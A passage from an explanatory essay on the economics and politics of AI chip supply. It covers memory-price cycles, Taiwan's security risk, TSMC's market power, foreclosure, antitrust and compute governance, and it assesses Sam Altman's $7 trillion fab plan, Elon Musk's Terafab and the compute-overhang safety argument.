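| 2006–2012 | Expanded for a boom in personal computers | Prices collapsed; Qimonda of Germany became insolvent in 2009 and Elpida of Japan in 2012 |
| 2017–2019 | Invested heavily while prices were high | Memory sales fell by about a third in 2019 |
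| 2021–2023 | Expanded during the pandemic | SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023 |
| 2023–2026 | Cut investment after the glut | AI demand grew, and memory ran short |

These cycles come from the delay between deciding to build a fab and opening it. When prices are high, every company has a reason to build, and none knows exactly how much capacity its competitors will add. The new fabs open together a few years later and prices collapse. The companies then stop building, which leads to the next shortage.

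Elpida's history supports the claim that failed bets end. A Japanese state bank invested 30 billion yen in the company in 2009, but Elpida went bankrupt three years later. Micron bought it in 2013 and still makes memory at its Hiroshima factory. The owners lost their money but the factory survived, which is an advantage of private failure that is easy to overlook.

The memory cycles are a less convincing defence of caution, though. Memory companies had good reason to be cautious in 2023, after losing billions in the glut. Micron cut its capital spending by about 40% that financial year, and SK Hynix cut its own by more than half. But those cuts reduced the supply of memory in the years when AI companies wanted much more of it, and so helped to cause a shortage that IDC does not expect to ease before the second half of 2028.

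Investors will also prefer somewhat less capacity than users would. Chipmakers lose money in a glut, when buyers get cheap chips, and make record profits in a shortage, when buyers pay more or go without. Thompson accepts that real competition among foundries could lead to an AI bubble, but he thinks a bubble would have benefits as well as drawbacks.

None of this shows that a government would have done better in 2023. Ordering more leading-edge fabs that year would have been right, but ordering more standard memory fabs in 2021 would have made the glut worse. A government could reduce the swings without predicting demand, for example by sharing the losses on fabs that companies start in a downturn. It would then have to pay for capacity that sometimes stood idle.

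### Security as a cost that no buyer pays

Wafer prices don't reflect all of the risk of making most advanced processors in Taiwan. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a war or blockade will stop Taiwan's chip exports, and that the world would lose $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year. A phone company that would lose $5 billion has reason to pay at most $50 million a year for a safer source. Much of the remaining loss would fall on carmakers' workers, hospital patients and others who never buy a wafer, so a foundry cannot charge them for moving production somewhere safer.

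Even companies that a political disaster would hurt directly may not pay enough to guard against it. Thompson observes that it is hard to get them to buy insurance against something that may never happen. He thinks a chip shortage is more likely to lead them to support Intel or Samsung, which would also spread production over more countries.

Security is the best argument for public money. AEI's *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy* defends the CHIPS Act on these grounds, while accepting that the Act has flaws and that security costs money. It credits the Act with taking the United States from being unable to make high-end chips to possibly leading the world. That is too generous, since TSMC announced its first Arizona fab two years before the Act passed, but the fab does give American buyers some protection.

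Defenders of the market reply that companies were already becoming more interested in diversifying their chip supply before the Act. Lincicome attributes this to the pandemic and political tensions. He also doubts that the subsidies bought much protection. In 2024 he expected TSMC's first Arizona fab to make 20,000 wafers a month with a 4-nanometre process, while TSMC's Taiwanese fabs were making 100,000 a month with a newer one. TSMC and Samsung had both indicated they would keep their most advanced manufacturing at home.

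The reply shows that a subsidy can be a poor way to buy security, but the cost it is meant to reduce is still real. A government could instead specify how many wafers a month the country would need in an emergency and invite companies to bid for a contract to provide that capacity. Lincicome and Zhu are more favourable to military procurement than to industrial policy, partly because the government is the customer and knows what it needs. A contract for emergency capacity would share some of that advantage, and investors would still decide how to fulfil it.

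Thompson raises another security problem about who receives the chips. If the United States alone had AI that gave it an overwhelming military advantage, China would have a reason to destroy TSMC's fabs. Thompson would therefore let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips and order from TSMC, so that China also depended on Taiwan, but he would ban sales of chipmaking equipment to Chinese fabs. Selling the chips would also strengthen China's AI industry, which is why others want to restrict the sales. Nvidia and TSMC cannot decide whether to sell to China by looking only at their own profits, because a sale can change the risk of war for everyone.

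### Market power

A company with few competitors can earn a great deal from a shortage. TSMC already has high profit margins and, according to Thompson, has been raising its prices. Customers accept the higher prices because the processor is still a small part of the cost of a whole system, and a failed move to another foundry could ruin a product. Each generation of chips costs more to develop and build for, so the number of leading-edge chipmakers has fallen from more than 20 in the early 2000s to three, even though such high profits should in theory attract new companies.

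The market's defenders can reply that TSMC is building as fast as it can get equipment, which is hardly how a monopolist would act if it wanted to keep chips scarce. They can also doubt whether governments are any good at creating competition, since US duties meant to protect Cray, an American supercomputer maker, left American buyers with less choice. The Commerce Department put duties of 454% on Japanese supercomputers in 1997. Cray's Japanese rival NEC then agreed to invest $25 million in Cray and gave it the exclusive right to sell NEC's machines in the United States, according to the Cato Institute paper.

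This is a good warning about protection, but it does not make the premise about rivals true. New competitors can enter businesses such as chip design when profits are high. But a newcomer to leading-edge chip manufacturing must spend tens of billions of dollars and wait years before it can sell anything, and by then the shortage that attracted it may have ended.

### Prices that other governments have changed

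Investors respond to prices that subsidies have already changed. Government incentives explain much of the cost gap between Asian and American fabs, so an investor who chooses Taiwan may be responding to subsidies as much as to an advantage in labour or skill. ITIF supports American grants because they offset foreign incentives.

One answer is that a foreign subsidy can benefit chip buyers. If South Korean taxpayers cover a fifth of the cost of a memory fab, phone makers everywhere may get cheaper memory. Matching the subsidy could also start an expensive competition between governments. Lincicome told Congress that American subsidies had already prompted Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the European Union and India to offer their own.

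Governments would also find it difficult to match foreign support accurately. Goldberg and colleagues found this support extremely hard to measure, because governments use many instruments and often support different parts of the supply chain. They therefore also estimated production subsidies indirectly, by looking for countries where chips cost less to make than other factors in their model could explain. An official trying to offset these subsidies exactly would face the same problem of scattered knowledge that Hayek described.

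Subsidies are less welcome to chip buyers if they drive unsubsidised chipmakers out of business and leave buyers dependent on a few companies or one region. Goldberg and colleagues also note that some countries may owe their strong position today to subsidies they no longer pay. If every government stopped subsidising chips tomorrow, TSMC would still have the experience, customers and suppliers it has built up. Investors would reasonably prefer it to a new competitor, even one that could eventually make chips just as cheaply.

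## The case against leaving chip supply in few hands

If investors keep choosing TSMC because it is already ahead, advanced chips will keep coming from very few companies. Critics object to this even when each investment makes commercial sense. They argue that advanced AI needs compute and has no substitute for it, so whoever controls compute can charge high prices or supply some buyers and not others. In their view, the company then uses its profits to buy political influence, which protects its position, and its leaders answer to hardly anyone. Some of these premises have much better evidence than others.

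### How far anything can replace compute

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that leading developers increased the compute used to train their best models about fourfold a year for 15 years. They were relying on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more training compute. They probably would not have spent so much if better programming could have produced the same gains.

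Better programming replaces some compute, but developers have mostly used the savings to build more capable models, and they still want more chips. Jai Vipra also wrote *Computational Power and AI* (2023) with Sarah Myers West for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. They cite an OpenAI estimate that matching a 2012 model took 44 times less computation in 2020 than it had originally. Faster chips alone would have cut the cost by a factor of only 11.

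Other substitutes have worked less well. Researchers have trained small models on the answers of large ones, but the AI Now Institute guide reports that the small models picked up the large ones' style and little of their ability. Training a large model on older chips would cost at least 33 times as much as on newer ones.

Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, replies that "there are many different ways of building AI" and thinks the industry settled on very large models partly because cloud companies, which can afford them, dominated AI research. Their dominance may well explain why other methods received less money, but it does not give a developer in 2026 a way to match the best models with few chips.

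The need for compute has not kept new developers out, however. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs in early 2024. By that November, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, which had been far ahead of its competitors a year earlier. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three best models within 17 months of its founding. The first premise is right about frontier developers, but they can compete fiercely while depending on the same chipmaker, as long as it sells to all of them.

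### Successive mark-ups

A company that controls a scarce input can raise its price, and the damage grows when several such companies sell to one another. As Akimitsu recounts, the economist Joseph Spengler showed in 1950 that a chain of monopolies charges more and produces less than a single monopoly would, an effect economists call double marginalisation.

Suppose an accelerator costs $20,000 to make and yearly demand is

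Q = 100 − P

where P is the price in thousands of dollars and Q is the number sold, in thousands. A single company that designs and makes the accelerators earns most by charging $60,000 and selling 40,000 of them. Now suppose a foundry makes them for a separate design company. The foundry earns most by charging the designer $60,000. The designer then adds its own margin, charges $80,000 and sells only 20,000.

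| Sellers | Final price | Accelerators sold | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies at every step | $20,000 | 80,000 | None |
| One monopoly | $60,000 | 40,000 | $1.6 billion |
| Two monopolies in a row | $80,000 | 20,000 | $1.2 billion |
| Three monopolies in a row | $90,000 | 10,000 | $0.7 billion |

The second margin hurts the companies as well as the buyers, because each company sets its price without counting the sales the other loses as a result. A merger between the foundry and the designer would lower the final price by $20,000. Korinek and Vipra accept this as a benefit of vertical integration, the ownership of successive production steps by one company.

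Real chip companies can avoid part of the problem without merging. TSMC and its customers discuss volumes as well as prices, and a designer that has committed to a large volume has less reason to restrict its sales. The number of margins also matters less during a shortage. If the fabs can make only 20,000 accelerators, buyers will bid the price up to $80,000 whether one company or two take a margin. The margins then mostly determine who gets the money, but they affect buyers again when the companies decide how much new capacity to build.

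### Starving a competitor

Foreclosure means withholding an input that rivals need, or using control of it to weaken them. A supplier has a reason to do this when it competes with its own customers, as a cloud company does if it rents chips to AI developers and also sells its own models.

Suppose a cloud company makes $80 million a year from renting 10,000 accelerators to a competing developer. If it ended the contract, the developer would lose its customers. They would bring the cloud company $200 million a year in profit if they all switched to its own model. Ending the contract pays if

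share of customers who switch × $200 million > lost rental profit

If the accelerators would otherwise stand idle, the cloud company loses the full $80 million, so more than 40% of the customers would have to switch for it to gain. In a shortage, however, it could quickly find another tenant. If that tenant brought in $70 million, the company would lose only $10 million and would gain if just over 5% switched. A shortage therefore makes foreclosure cheaper for the supplier when the victim has the fewest alternatives.

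Suppliers have favoured some buyers. Nvidia gave the small cloud company CoreWeave early access to the H100 in November 2022 and invested in it soon afterwards, according to the AI Now Institute guide. Some observers thought Nvidia was also limiting supplies to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were developing their own chips. Microsoft later agreed to rent GPUs from CoreWeave.

This case shows how much a dominant supplier can affect which companies grow. But it is a poor example of the harm critics fear, because Nvidia's choice helped small cloud companies compete with very large ones. A supplier usually wants many customers competing for its product, but has more reason to exclude a customer that also competes with it.

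In 2024 Korinek and Vipra worried that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could "strangle" OpenAI to favour Microsoft's own models. OpenAI has since signed contracts with Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX rents a whole data centre to Anthropic, which competes with SpaceX's own AI business. Anthropic may be paying a large premium, so SpaceX probably decided the rent was worth more than holding back a competitor.

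These deals suggest that foreclosure was not a serious problem for the largest developers in early 2026. Smaller developers have less to offer, and even a large one could be in trouble if an owner thought it was about to take the whole market. The danger may also grow if OpenAI and Anthropic keep taking a larger share of the world's compute, because extra chips for one leading developer would increasingly have to come from another.

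### From economic to political power

Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the family that ruled Florence, in which a company uses money to gain political power and then uses that power to make more money. In Zingales (2017), *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, the circle starts with market power because a dominant company has the means to influence politics and more to lose if a government regulates it or takes part of its profits.

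A company can gain influence without bribery because officials may hope to work there later. That hope is more realistic if the company looks certain to survive. Zingales notes that during the 2008 financial crisis, a future job at JPMorgan Chase was a credible prospect, while Citigroup might have failed before it could hire anyone.

The East India Company, a historical example of concentrated control over trade, began in 1600 with a 15-year monopoly and kept part of it until 1833. When Parliament allowed a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the competitor to force a merger. It then lent the Treasury £3.2 million, and the government renewed the company's monopoly.

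Chipmakers fit this pattern only partly. They lobby for tax credits and tariff exemptions, and most of the CHIPS Act's grants and loans went to four companies that were already large. The AI Now Institute guide warned in 2023 that subsidies could strengthen dominant chipmakers even while spreading their factories across more countries. But unlike the East India Company, TSMC and ASML have no legal monopoly. Their lead comes mainly from skill and many years of investment. Subsidies make that lead cheaper to keep, but both companies would probably still be ahead without the recent subsidies.

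Zingales credits several changes with helping to break the circle in the United States, including a 1907 ban on corporate donations to federal candidates, stronger antitrust laws and the break-up of large financial and utility companies in the 1930s. New technology can also end a company's dominance, as online video did to the rental chain Blockbuster. Zingales does not object to temporary market power that rewards innovation, but sees a greater danger in a company that can use politics to keep the next technology out.

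AI could make economic power much harder to challenge. Korinek and Vipra consider a future in which AI can do any intellectual work, so the market for AI models becomes the whole economy. A company that controlled the best models would then have social and political power as well as market power. Its lead could also grow, because better models would help it develop their successors faster. Korinek and Vipra called the full scenario speculative in 2024, but AI has advanced a lot since then and already writes much of the code at leading developers. Privileged access to compute could strengthen a company's lead, since research on new models also needs chips.

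### Who the owners answer to

Shareholders are supposed to restrain the people who run a company. At large American corporations, shareholders rarely remove a director, according to Zingales, and boards sometimes reappoint directors who failed to win enough votes. Hostile takeovers, which once threatened bad managers, have almost disappeared.

Some owners of compute are even harder to remove. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Other shareholders could sell their shares but could not outvote them. Meta and Google owned about a third of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. In its report *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute complains more broadly that companies are spending billions on compute, often with government support, while the public has little say.

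The fourth premise is weaker for the chipmakers themselves, because the people who run them do have to answer to someone. No founder controls TSMC or ASML, and both depend on a few very powerful customers. Governments also have power over them. ASML needs the Dutch government's permission even to repair some of the machines it has sold to China, according to the AI Now Institute guide. But a small AI developer or a buyer of cheap phones has almost no influence over either company.

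### Whether splitting production would waste money

Defenders of large chipmakers argue that scale makes chips cheaper. Every foundry has to develop its own manufacturing process, so a second foundry repeats much of the first one's work. The cost of a leading-edge fab rose from about $7 billion in 2017 to more than $20 billion by 2023, according to the AI Now Institute guide.

Experience also lowers a foundry's costs. Goldberg and colleagues estimated a learning rate of about 22%, which implies that a foundry with half as much experience would have costs about 28% higher if it learned nothing from others. Breaking TSMC into two equal companies could therefore be very expensive.

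A competitor could charge less than TSMC even if its manufacturing costs were higher. TSMC spends about $34 on manufacturing for every $100 of sales. A rival with costs 28% higher would spend about $44 to make the same chips. If it sold them for $80, it would have about $36 left for research, other expenses and profit. Making the chips would use more resources, but customers would save $20 and have a second supplier.

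A growing market also makes room for more companies. The AI Now Institute guide described a chip market growing by 7% a year while manufacturing costs grew by 11%, which would leave room for fewer and fewer foundries. TSMC's sales are now growing much faster than that. If demand stays nearly this strong, a new foundry could reach an efficient size without making TSMC smaller, but if demand collapses, there may not be enough orders for both.

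### When the new competitor is already powerful

Few organisations can afford a leading-edge fab, so a new competitor to TSMC would probably belong to someone very rich. Critics of concentration may dislike that, but the competitor could still help other buyers.

Suppose an AI company buys 20,000 wafers a month from TSMC, then builds a fab that makes 50,000 a month. Even if it keeps the fab's entire output, it no longer needs the 20,000 from TSMC, so other companies can buy those. The company gains 30,000 wafers a month and everyone else gains 20,000. Its competitors have more supply than before, although they may have fallen further behind it. They would benefit more if the fab sold some of its output.

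Building a new fab reduces dependence on a few suppliers only if it adds to the world's capacity, which it may not do while lithography machines are scarce. It also matters who runs the fab. If TSMC operated Elon Musk's planned Terafab, as TSMC wanted to, the output would still depend on TSMC.

### Control by the state

Governments, too, can abuse control of chips. AIER, an American free-market research institute, objects that Zingales overlooks that governments could take effective control of corporations. The pressure on Intel to hand over shares in 2025 supports the objection, as do China's restrictions on gallium exports.

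Elections and courts give chip buyers only limited protection from a government that controls supply, although critics of private power can cite them as checks. Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it only in some countries. Even there, a company that loses its chip supply could fail long before the next election, and foreign buyers have no vote.

A better reply is that a government can limit private control without owning the chipmaker. If it publishes a rule requiring equal treatment of buyers, and buyers can enforce that rule in court, officials have much less discretion than they would as owners. Companies will lobby the officials who write the rule, but that lobbying is easier to observe than private pressure on one chipmaker.

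### Fewer suppliers are easier to regulate

Some people who worry about dangerous AI see an advantage in concentrated supply. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, summarises a report in which nineteen researchers argue that governments could use compute to govern AI. Software and data are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that officials can count. Large data centres are hard to hide, and their owners can refuse to serve a particular user. Because few companies make advanced chips, a government can find out where most of the chips went by questioning those companies. American export controls on China depend heavily on this concentration of supply.

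To control exports, regulators need a manageable number of suppliers, but that number can be more than one. Control would be much harder if fifty companies in thirty countries made advanced accelerators. If Samsung and Intel each made as many leading-edge chips as TSMC, officials would have three large foundries to inspect, and all three would still buy their EUV machines from ASML.

Regulators can also study large data centres by satellite without help from chipmakers, as Cottier and Bye did in China. But sales records would give a far more accurate count of the chips inside, so suppliers' cooperation is still valuable.

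Heim and colleagues acknowledge that governing compute could create new risks for society. If developers needed a licence to use large amounts of it, established companies could press for rules that shut out newcomers. A central register of chips would be an attractive target for spies. A government with the power to cut off dangerous AI projects can also use it against harmless ones it dislikes.

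A related objection is that expanding chip supply could speed up AI development. Korinek and Vipra warn that competition may lead AI developers to cut corners on safety, and that society might have to give up some competition if AI becomes dangerous enough. Their warning is about developers, but more foundries could have a similar effect by making compute cheaper for everyone. For anyone who wants AI development to slow down, this is a drawback of expanding chip supply.

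### What antitrust can reach

The main remedies affect different parts of the supply chain.

| Remedy | What it can change | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust law | Mergers, exclusive deals and some refusals to supply | A lead won by making better products; foreign export bans |
| Duty to supply on equal terms | How an owner divides the existing supply | The total supply |
| Second foundry funded by customers | The number of leading-edge chipmakers | Dependence on ASML |
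| Public ownership | Who controls a particular foundry or data centre | Dependence on its private suppliers |

Akimitsu argues that antitrust can reach cloud companies and AI developers but not the most concentrated steps in the supply chain, because these are under foreign or state control. This is clearly right about gallium, because Chinese officials decide who can export it and an American or European competition authority cannot overrule them.

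Nationality is less of an obstacle when regulators act against private companies. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, a British chip designer that belonged to SoftBank of Japan. Nvidia abandoned the purchase in 2022. European authorities could likewise act against ASML if it abused its position.

The larger difficulty is that TSMC and ASML do not need mergers to stay ahead, and American law does not forbid a monopoly won with a better product. A court could stop TSMC from punishing customers who also order from Intel, but it could not create another company that can make EUV machines.

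Antitrust can do more at the cloud end of the supply chain. The AI Now Institute guide proposes separating cloud services from AI development, which would remove the motive for foreclosure in the earlier example but also lose any savings from running the two together. A further proposal, to separate cloud services from chip design, might backfire. Google's TPUs are the most important alternative to Nvidia's chips, so the accelerator market would become more concentrated if Google had to stop designing them and no independent company took over the designs.

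### Equal terms for every buyer

A government could let owners keep their chips and factories but forbid them to favour particular customers. Korinek and Vipra point to American utility law, which requires electricity companies to charge similar customers the same price for similar service. They suggest such a rule for AI models, and the AI Now Institute guide proposes one for suppliers of computing power.

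The rule would work best if applied to cloud companies. It could require Google or Amazon to offer outside developers the same prices and waiting times as its own AI teams, and a regulator could compare the contracts with internal records. Existing law may be too slow. Korinek and Vipra note that under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a company has to meet the criteria for a "gatekeeper" for three years before the strictest duties apply.

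Equal treatment is harder to define for wafers. Suppose a foundry has 100 wafers, and two customers need 80 and 40. If it cuts both orders in the same proportion, they get about 67 and 33. But if the smaller customer claimed to need 80 as well, each would get 50, leaving the smaller one with ten more than it needs and the larger one 30 short.

The foundry could discourage false orders by demanding deposits or take-or-pay contracts, though both would again favour customers with plenty of cash. A regulator could reserve some wafers for smaller buyers, but it would then be deciding who deserves them, and the rule was meant to avoid that kind of discretion.

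### Paying for a second foundry

Customers could instead fund a competitor to TSMC by placing large, long-term orders with Samsung, Intel or a newcomer. Only this remedy or a successful public foundry would add a leading-edge chipmaker, and either would take years.

The main obstacle is that each customer would prefer someone else to pay. Suppose a second foundry needs $2 billion a year in extra payments to survive and would save each of ten customers $300 million a year. Together they would come out $1 billion a year ahead, but none would spend $2 billion alone to save $300 million. They would have to share the cost, and competition authorities would want to make sure the agreement did not also fix prices or exclude other buyers.

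In 2012 the chipmakers Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought a combined 23% of ASML and promised it €1.38 billion for research, including work on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. The money helped produce a machine that all three could buy, but because it all went to one company, it did not create a second supplier.

A second source also has to survive after the first shortage ends. Akimitsu recounts that Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium they could get from it, because nobody will invest in extraction if a Chinese price cut could put them out of business. A new foundry would face the same risk from TSMC, so its customers would have to commit to paying more even after TSMC had wafers to spare.

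### Public ownership

Governments can buy compute for people whom commercial suppliers neglect. For example, researchers used France's public Jean Zay supercomputer to train BLOOM, a large language model they built as an open project. A public data centre can reserve time for universities or small companies even when a commercial customer would pay more.

Most governments have been able to do this only on a small scale. The AI Now Institute guide contrasts national programmes costing hundreds of millions of dollars with the $35 billion that Amazon planned to spend on data centres in Virginia alone. An American plan for a national AI research resource would probably have relied on the large cloud companies for some of its computing. Even a government that builds its own data centre has to buy accelerators, usually from Nvidia, and so still depends on TSMC.

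Owning a foundry would let a government control chip supply much closer to where chips are made, provided it had enough votes to direct the company. The American government does not have enough votes to direct Intel. A publicly controlled foundry could reserve wafers for small buyers, but it would first have to make leading-edge chips reliably, which Japan's Rapidus has not yet done on a commercial scale.

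## Personal ambition as an objection to the largest chip plans

Two plans for new chip factories were so large that people argued about the men behind them as much as about the factories. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sought trillions of dollars in 2024, and Elon Musk announced Terafab in 2026. Critics called both men reckless, vain or power-hungry. If they are right, their objection applies even if private investors willingly pay for the factories and the factories take business from TSMC.

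### Altman's $7 trillion

On 8 February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about expanding the world's capacity to make chips and power AI. One person familiar with the talks said the project might need $5 trillion to $7 trillion. The chip industry had sales of about $527 billion in 2023, so the higher figure equalled about 13 years of sales at that level.

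Investors would have paid for dozens of fabs, and an established chipmaker, preferably TSMC, would have built and operated them. OpenAI would not have owned the fabs but would have promised to buy many of the chips. It then had revenue of only about $2 billion a year, so its promise would have given the investors little protection if demand fell short.

The Information, a technology news site, soon reported that $7 trillion was instead the total that everyone involved might spend over many years, including on land, power and data centres. Altman said in a March interview that he had never claimed to be raising $7 trillion. In September the *New York Times* reported that he had told TSMC about a $7 trillion project with 36 fabs and additional data centres. At $28 billion each, 36 fabs would cost about $1 trillion, so most of the money must have been for other things. But the fabs alone would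 still have cost 34 times TSMC's capital expenditure that year.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said such estimates did not account for how much faster chips would become. C.C. Wei of TSMC called Altman "too aggressive for me to believe". According to the *Times*, TSMC's executives privately called Altman a "podcasting bro" and thought even a few extra fabs would be very risky.

Nobody built the fabs, and Altman turned to data centres instead. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres in the United States over four years. OpenAI also helped design its own accelerator, which TSMC makes.

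### Terafab

Musk's plan is further along. It has two sites, according to Teslarati. At a research fab on Tesla's campus in Austin, engineers are supposed to design, make and test a chip within days. The full-scale plant would need thousands of acres and more than 10 gigawatts of power, so SpaceX is building it in Grimes County, a rural area northwest of Houston.

Terafab would make processors and memory, then package and test them on the same site. The chips are for Tesla's robots and driverless taxis and for data centres that SpaceX wants to put into orbit, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). Terafab's main customers would be its owners, whereas investors in Altman's plan would have depended on OpenAI to buy the chips.

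The announced cost has changed several times. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter by Cape Fear Advisors, traces the early figures through company documents and press coverage. The May figures are from Bloomberg's *SpaceX Flags at Least $55 Billion Investment in Chip Plant* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| March and April | $20–25 billion | The fab as first announced |
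| May | $55 billion | Initial phases in Grimes County |
| May | $119 billion | All phases |
| June | $5 billion | Minimum investment under the county tax agreement |
| August | $16.8 billion | First phase |

The August figure covers only one of four phases, so it does not mean that the project had shrunk. According to the Texas Comptroller (2026), the state's chief financial officer, SpaceX told the state that it would decide after finishing each phase whether to build the next. Under the county agreement, SpaceX has to invest only $5 billion by the end of 2030 to keep its tax relief, and Cape Fear Advisors reports that 90% of that would be enough.

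SpaceX and Tesla have not published how much of the $16.8 billion each will pay. When SpaceX filed in May to sell shares to the public, it disclosed only a "general framework" with Tesla, as Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026) points out. The two companies had not settled the financial terms or who would own the technology. Tesla did hire Terafab's first named director, a former Intel manufacturing manager, in June.

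Intel joined the project in April, and Musk has said that the fab will use Intel's 14A process, which would spare Terafab years of developing its own. But the May filing warned that neither Intel nor Tesla had to stay, and by late October the companies had still not explained Intel's role, according to *SpaceX and Tesla’s Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* (Cherney, 2026). Musk also said there had been talks about working with TSMC, but later said Terafab would run the plant itself.

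Jin (2026) reported in *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*, with photographs of the site, that builders had poured concrete foundations in Grimes County by late September. On 20 October Musk said he hoped to have a working test chip from Austin around May or June 2027 and volume production by the third quarter of 2028. He put "big error bars" on the second date. When an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines, Musk thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries but did not answer directly.

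### What a bad motive would prove

Critics who say that a plan serves someone's ambition may mean that the person's motive is bad, that ambition has clouded the person's judgement, or that nobody will be able to stop the project if it goes wrong. They often make all three accusations at once, though each needs different evidence.

Musk is open about how large his ambitions are. Terafab's website, quoted in ABC News' *What to know about Elon Musk's massive $16.8 billion chip factory* (2026), describes future humans who "compete over building the largest facilities in the solar system". This may be vanity, but a wafer is just as useful whatever its maker's motives, and a bad motive is not a reason to reject a fab if the costs and demand justify it.

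A builder's motives matter more when outsiders have to take the builder's word for something. Electrek finds the timing of Terafab suspicious, since Musk announced it two months before SpaceX filed for its share sale, and an exciting plan can raise the price of shares. Altman had invested heavily in Helion, a company developing fusion power, and might have gained from a boom in demand for electricity for AI. These interests do not show that either man's forecasts are false, but they are good reasons to look for other evidence. SpaceX's May filing provides some, warning investors that the company might never achieve its objectives for Terafab.

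### Compute overhang and OpenAI's safety argument

Some critics doubted Altman's motives because his plan seemed to contradict what he had written about safety a year earlier. The dispute was about compute overhang, a stock of unused computing power that could let AI advance suddenly.

Suppose researchers discover a method that lets one chip do the work of one scientist. If the world has a million spare chips, it gains a million artificial scientists and can add more only as fast as factories make chips. If the discovery comes years later, when there are 100 million spare chips, the world gains 100 million artificial scientists almost at once. Society would then have much less time to notice and correct problems.

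In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, an essay from February 2023, Altman used this idea to defend OpenAI's hurry to build human-level AI. He argued that developing it early would probably mean a smaller overhang and therefore a slower, safer transition. This argument depends on a limited supply of chips to slow AI down, but a year later Altman was trying to increase that supply enormously.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the chip plan destroyed OpenAI's whole justification for its strategy. He also thought the United States would be foolish to let the new fabs go to the Emirates. Other critics said more chips would bring dangerous AI sooner and make it improve faster once it arrived. Some concluded that OpenAI cared about safety only as long as it did not slow the company down.

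One of these critics tried to work out why anyone would want trillions of dollars. Each generation of OpenAI's models had cost very roughly 30 times as much to train as the one before. GPT-4 had cost about $100 million, so a model three generations later would cost over $2 trillion. If nobody raised that much at once, ordinary companies would add fabs and power plants gradually over decades, which the critic thought would be safer. In practice, gradual building has been fast, and the world's AI compute has more than tripled every year without any of Altman's fabs.

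Altman's defenders said he simply thought faster progress was good. New medicines and greater wealth could benefit people alive today, and someone who cares mainly about those people may accept more risk than someone who gives great weight to future generations. Critics answered that most people would not accept even a small chance of human extinction to get those benefits a little earlier.

The defenders' explanation makes Altman's plan more understandable, but it does not defend the essay's argument, because it gives a different reason for hurrying. A better defence is that an overhang consists of unused chips, and during a shortage developers put new chips to work immediately, so a steady expansion need not create one. But the expansion would still weaken the limit on AI's growth that made Altman's original argument reassuring.

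Another reply was that the new fabs would have sold chips to many companies, which does not fit the accusation that Altman wanted to control AI. That is a fair answer, but those sales would have made the safety problem worse by giving more developers the chips.

The inconsistency is grounds for trusting Altman's stated reasons less, but it does not settle whether making more chips is dangerous. If it is, the danger is the same when TSMC, which hardly anyone accuses of personal ambition, builds fabs from its own profits.

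### Whether the plans were bad judgement

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, published seven reasons for the world to say no to Altman. Four are costs to other people: energy use and its effect on the climate, the use of water and minerals, the use of artists' and writers' work without payment, and harms such as misinformation and cybercrime. Marcus also argued that the $7 trillion could do more good elsewhere, since it was almost ten times what the United States spends on schools in a year. He warned that a project of that size would be too big to fail and that its collapse could cause a worldwide depression. Finally, he argued that competition for scarce minerals could lead to war and that nobody knew how to control advanced AI.

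None of these reasons depends on Altman's character, and all would apply equally to a government committee with the same plan. Several are serious, but they are objections to spending $7 trillion on AI, so they are weaker if the real sum is smaller or is spent over decades. Spread over 20 years, $7 trillion would be about half of what America spends on schools each year.

Marcus's one personal criticism is that Altman had never sold a company of his own. This is wrong, since Altman sold his first company, Loopt, for about $43 million in 2012. However, a sale of that size is hardly evidence that he could manage trillions of dollars.

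The investor Phil Libin, whom Marcus quotes, made the more practical objection that nobody yet knew which specialised chips AI would need, so Altman might have built factories all over the world for the wrong product. Libin recalled Sony's Betamax video recorders, which lost to a rival format, and the telecommunications company WorldCom, which laid optical fibre long before anyone needed it.

Altman replied to his critics that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write newsletters predicting failure. This does not answer any of their arguments. The shortage of 2026 is a much better answer, because it showed that he was right to want more fabs while TSMC was cutting its spending. Libin's worry also turned out to be exaggerated, since the main accelerators of 2026 all use TSMC's general-purpose N3 process. (Fabs started in early 2024 would still have come too late for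 most of that year's shortage.)

Altman was right that chip production needed to expand, but his plan for 36 fabs was far too large, at least for this decade. If each fab made 50,000 wafers a month, they could supply about 140 million Rubin-class accelerators a year. At 2 kilowatts each, one year's output would draw 280 gigawatts, more than half of the average electricity use of the United States.

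Musk's long-term goal is larger still. Terafab is supposed to produce one terawatt of computing hardware a year, meaning chips that together draw 1,000 gigawatts. On the same assumptions:

1 terawatt / 2 kilowatts = 500 million accelerators a year

500 million accelerators / 6.4 per wafer = 78 million wafers a year

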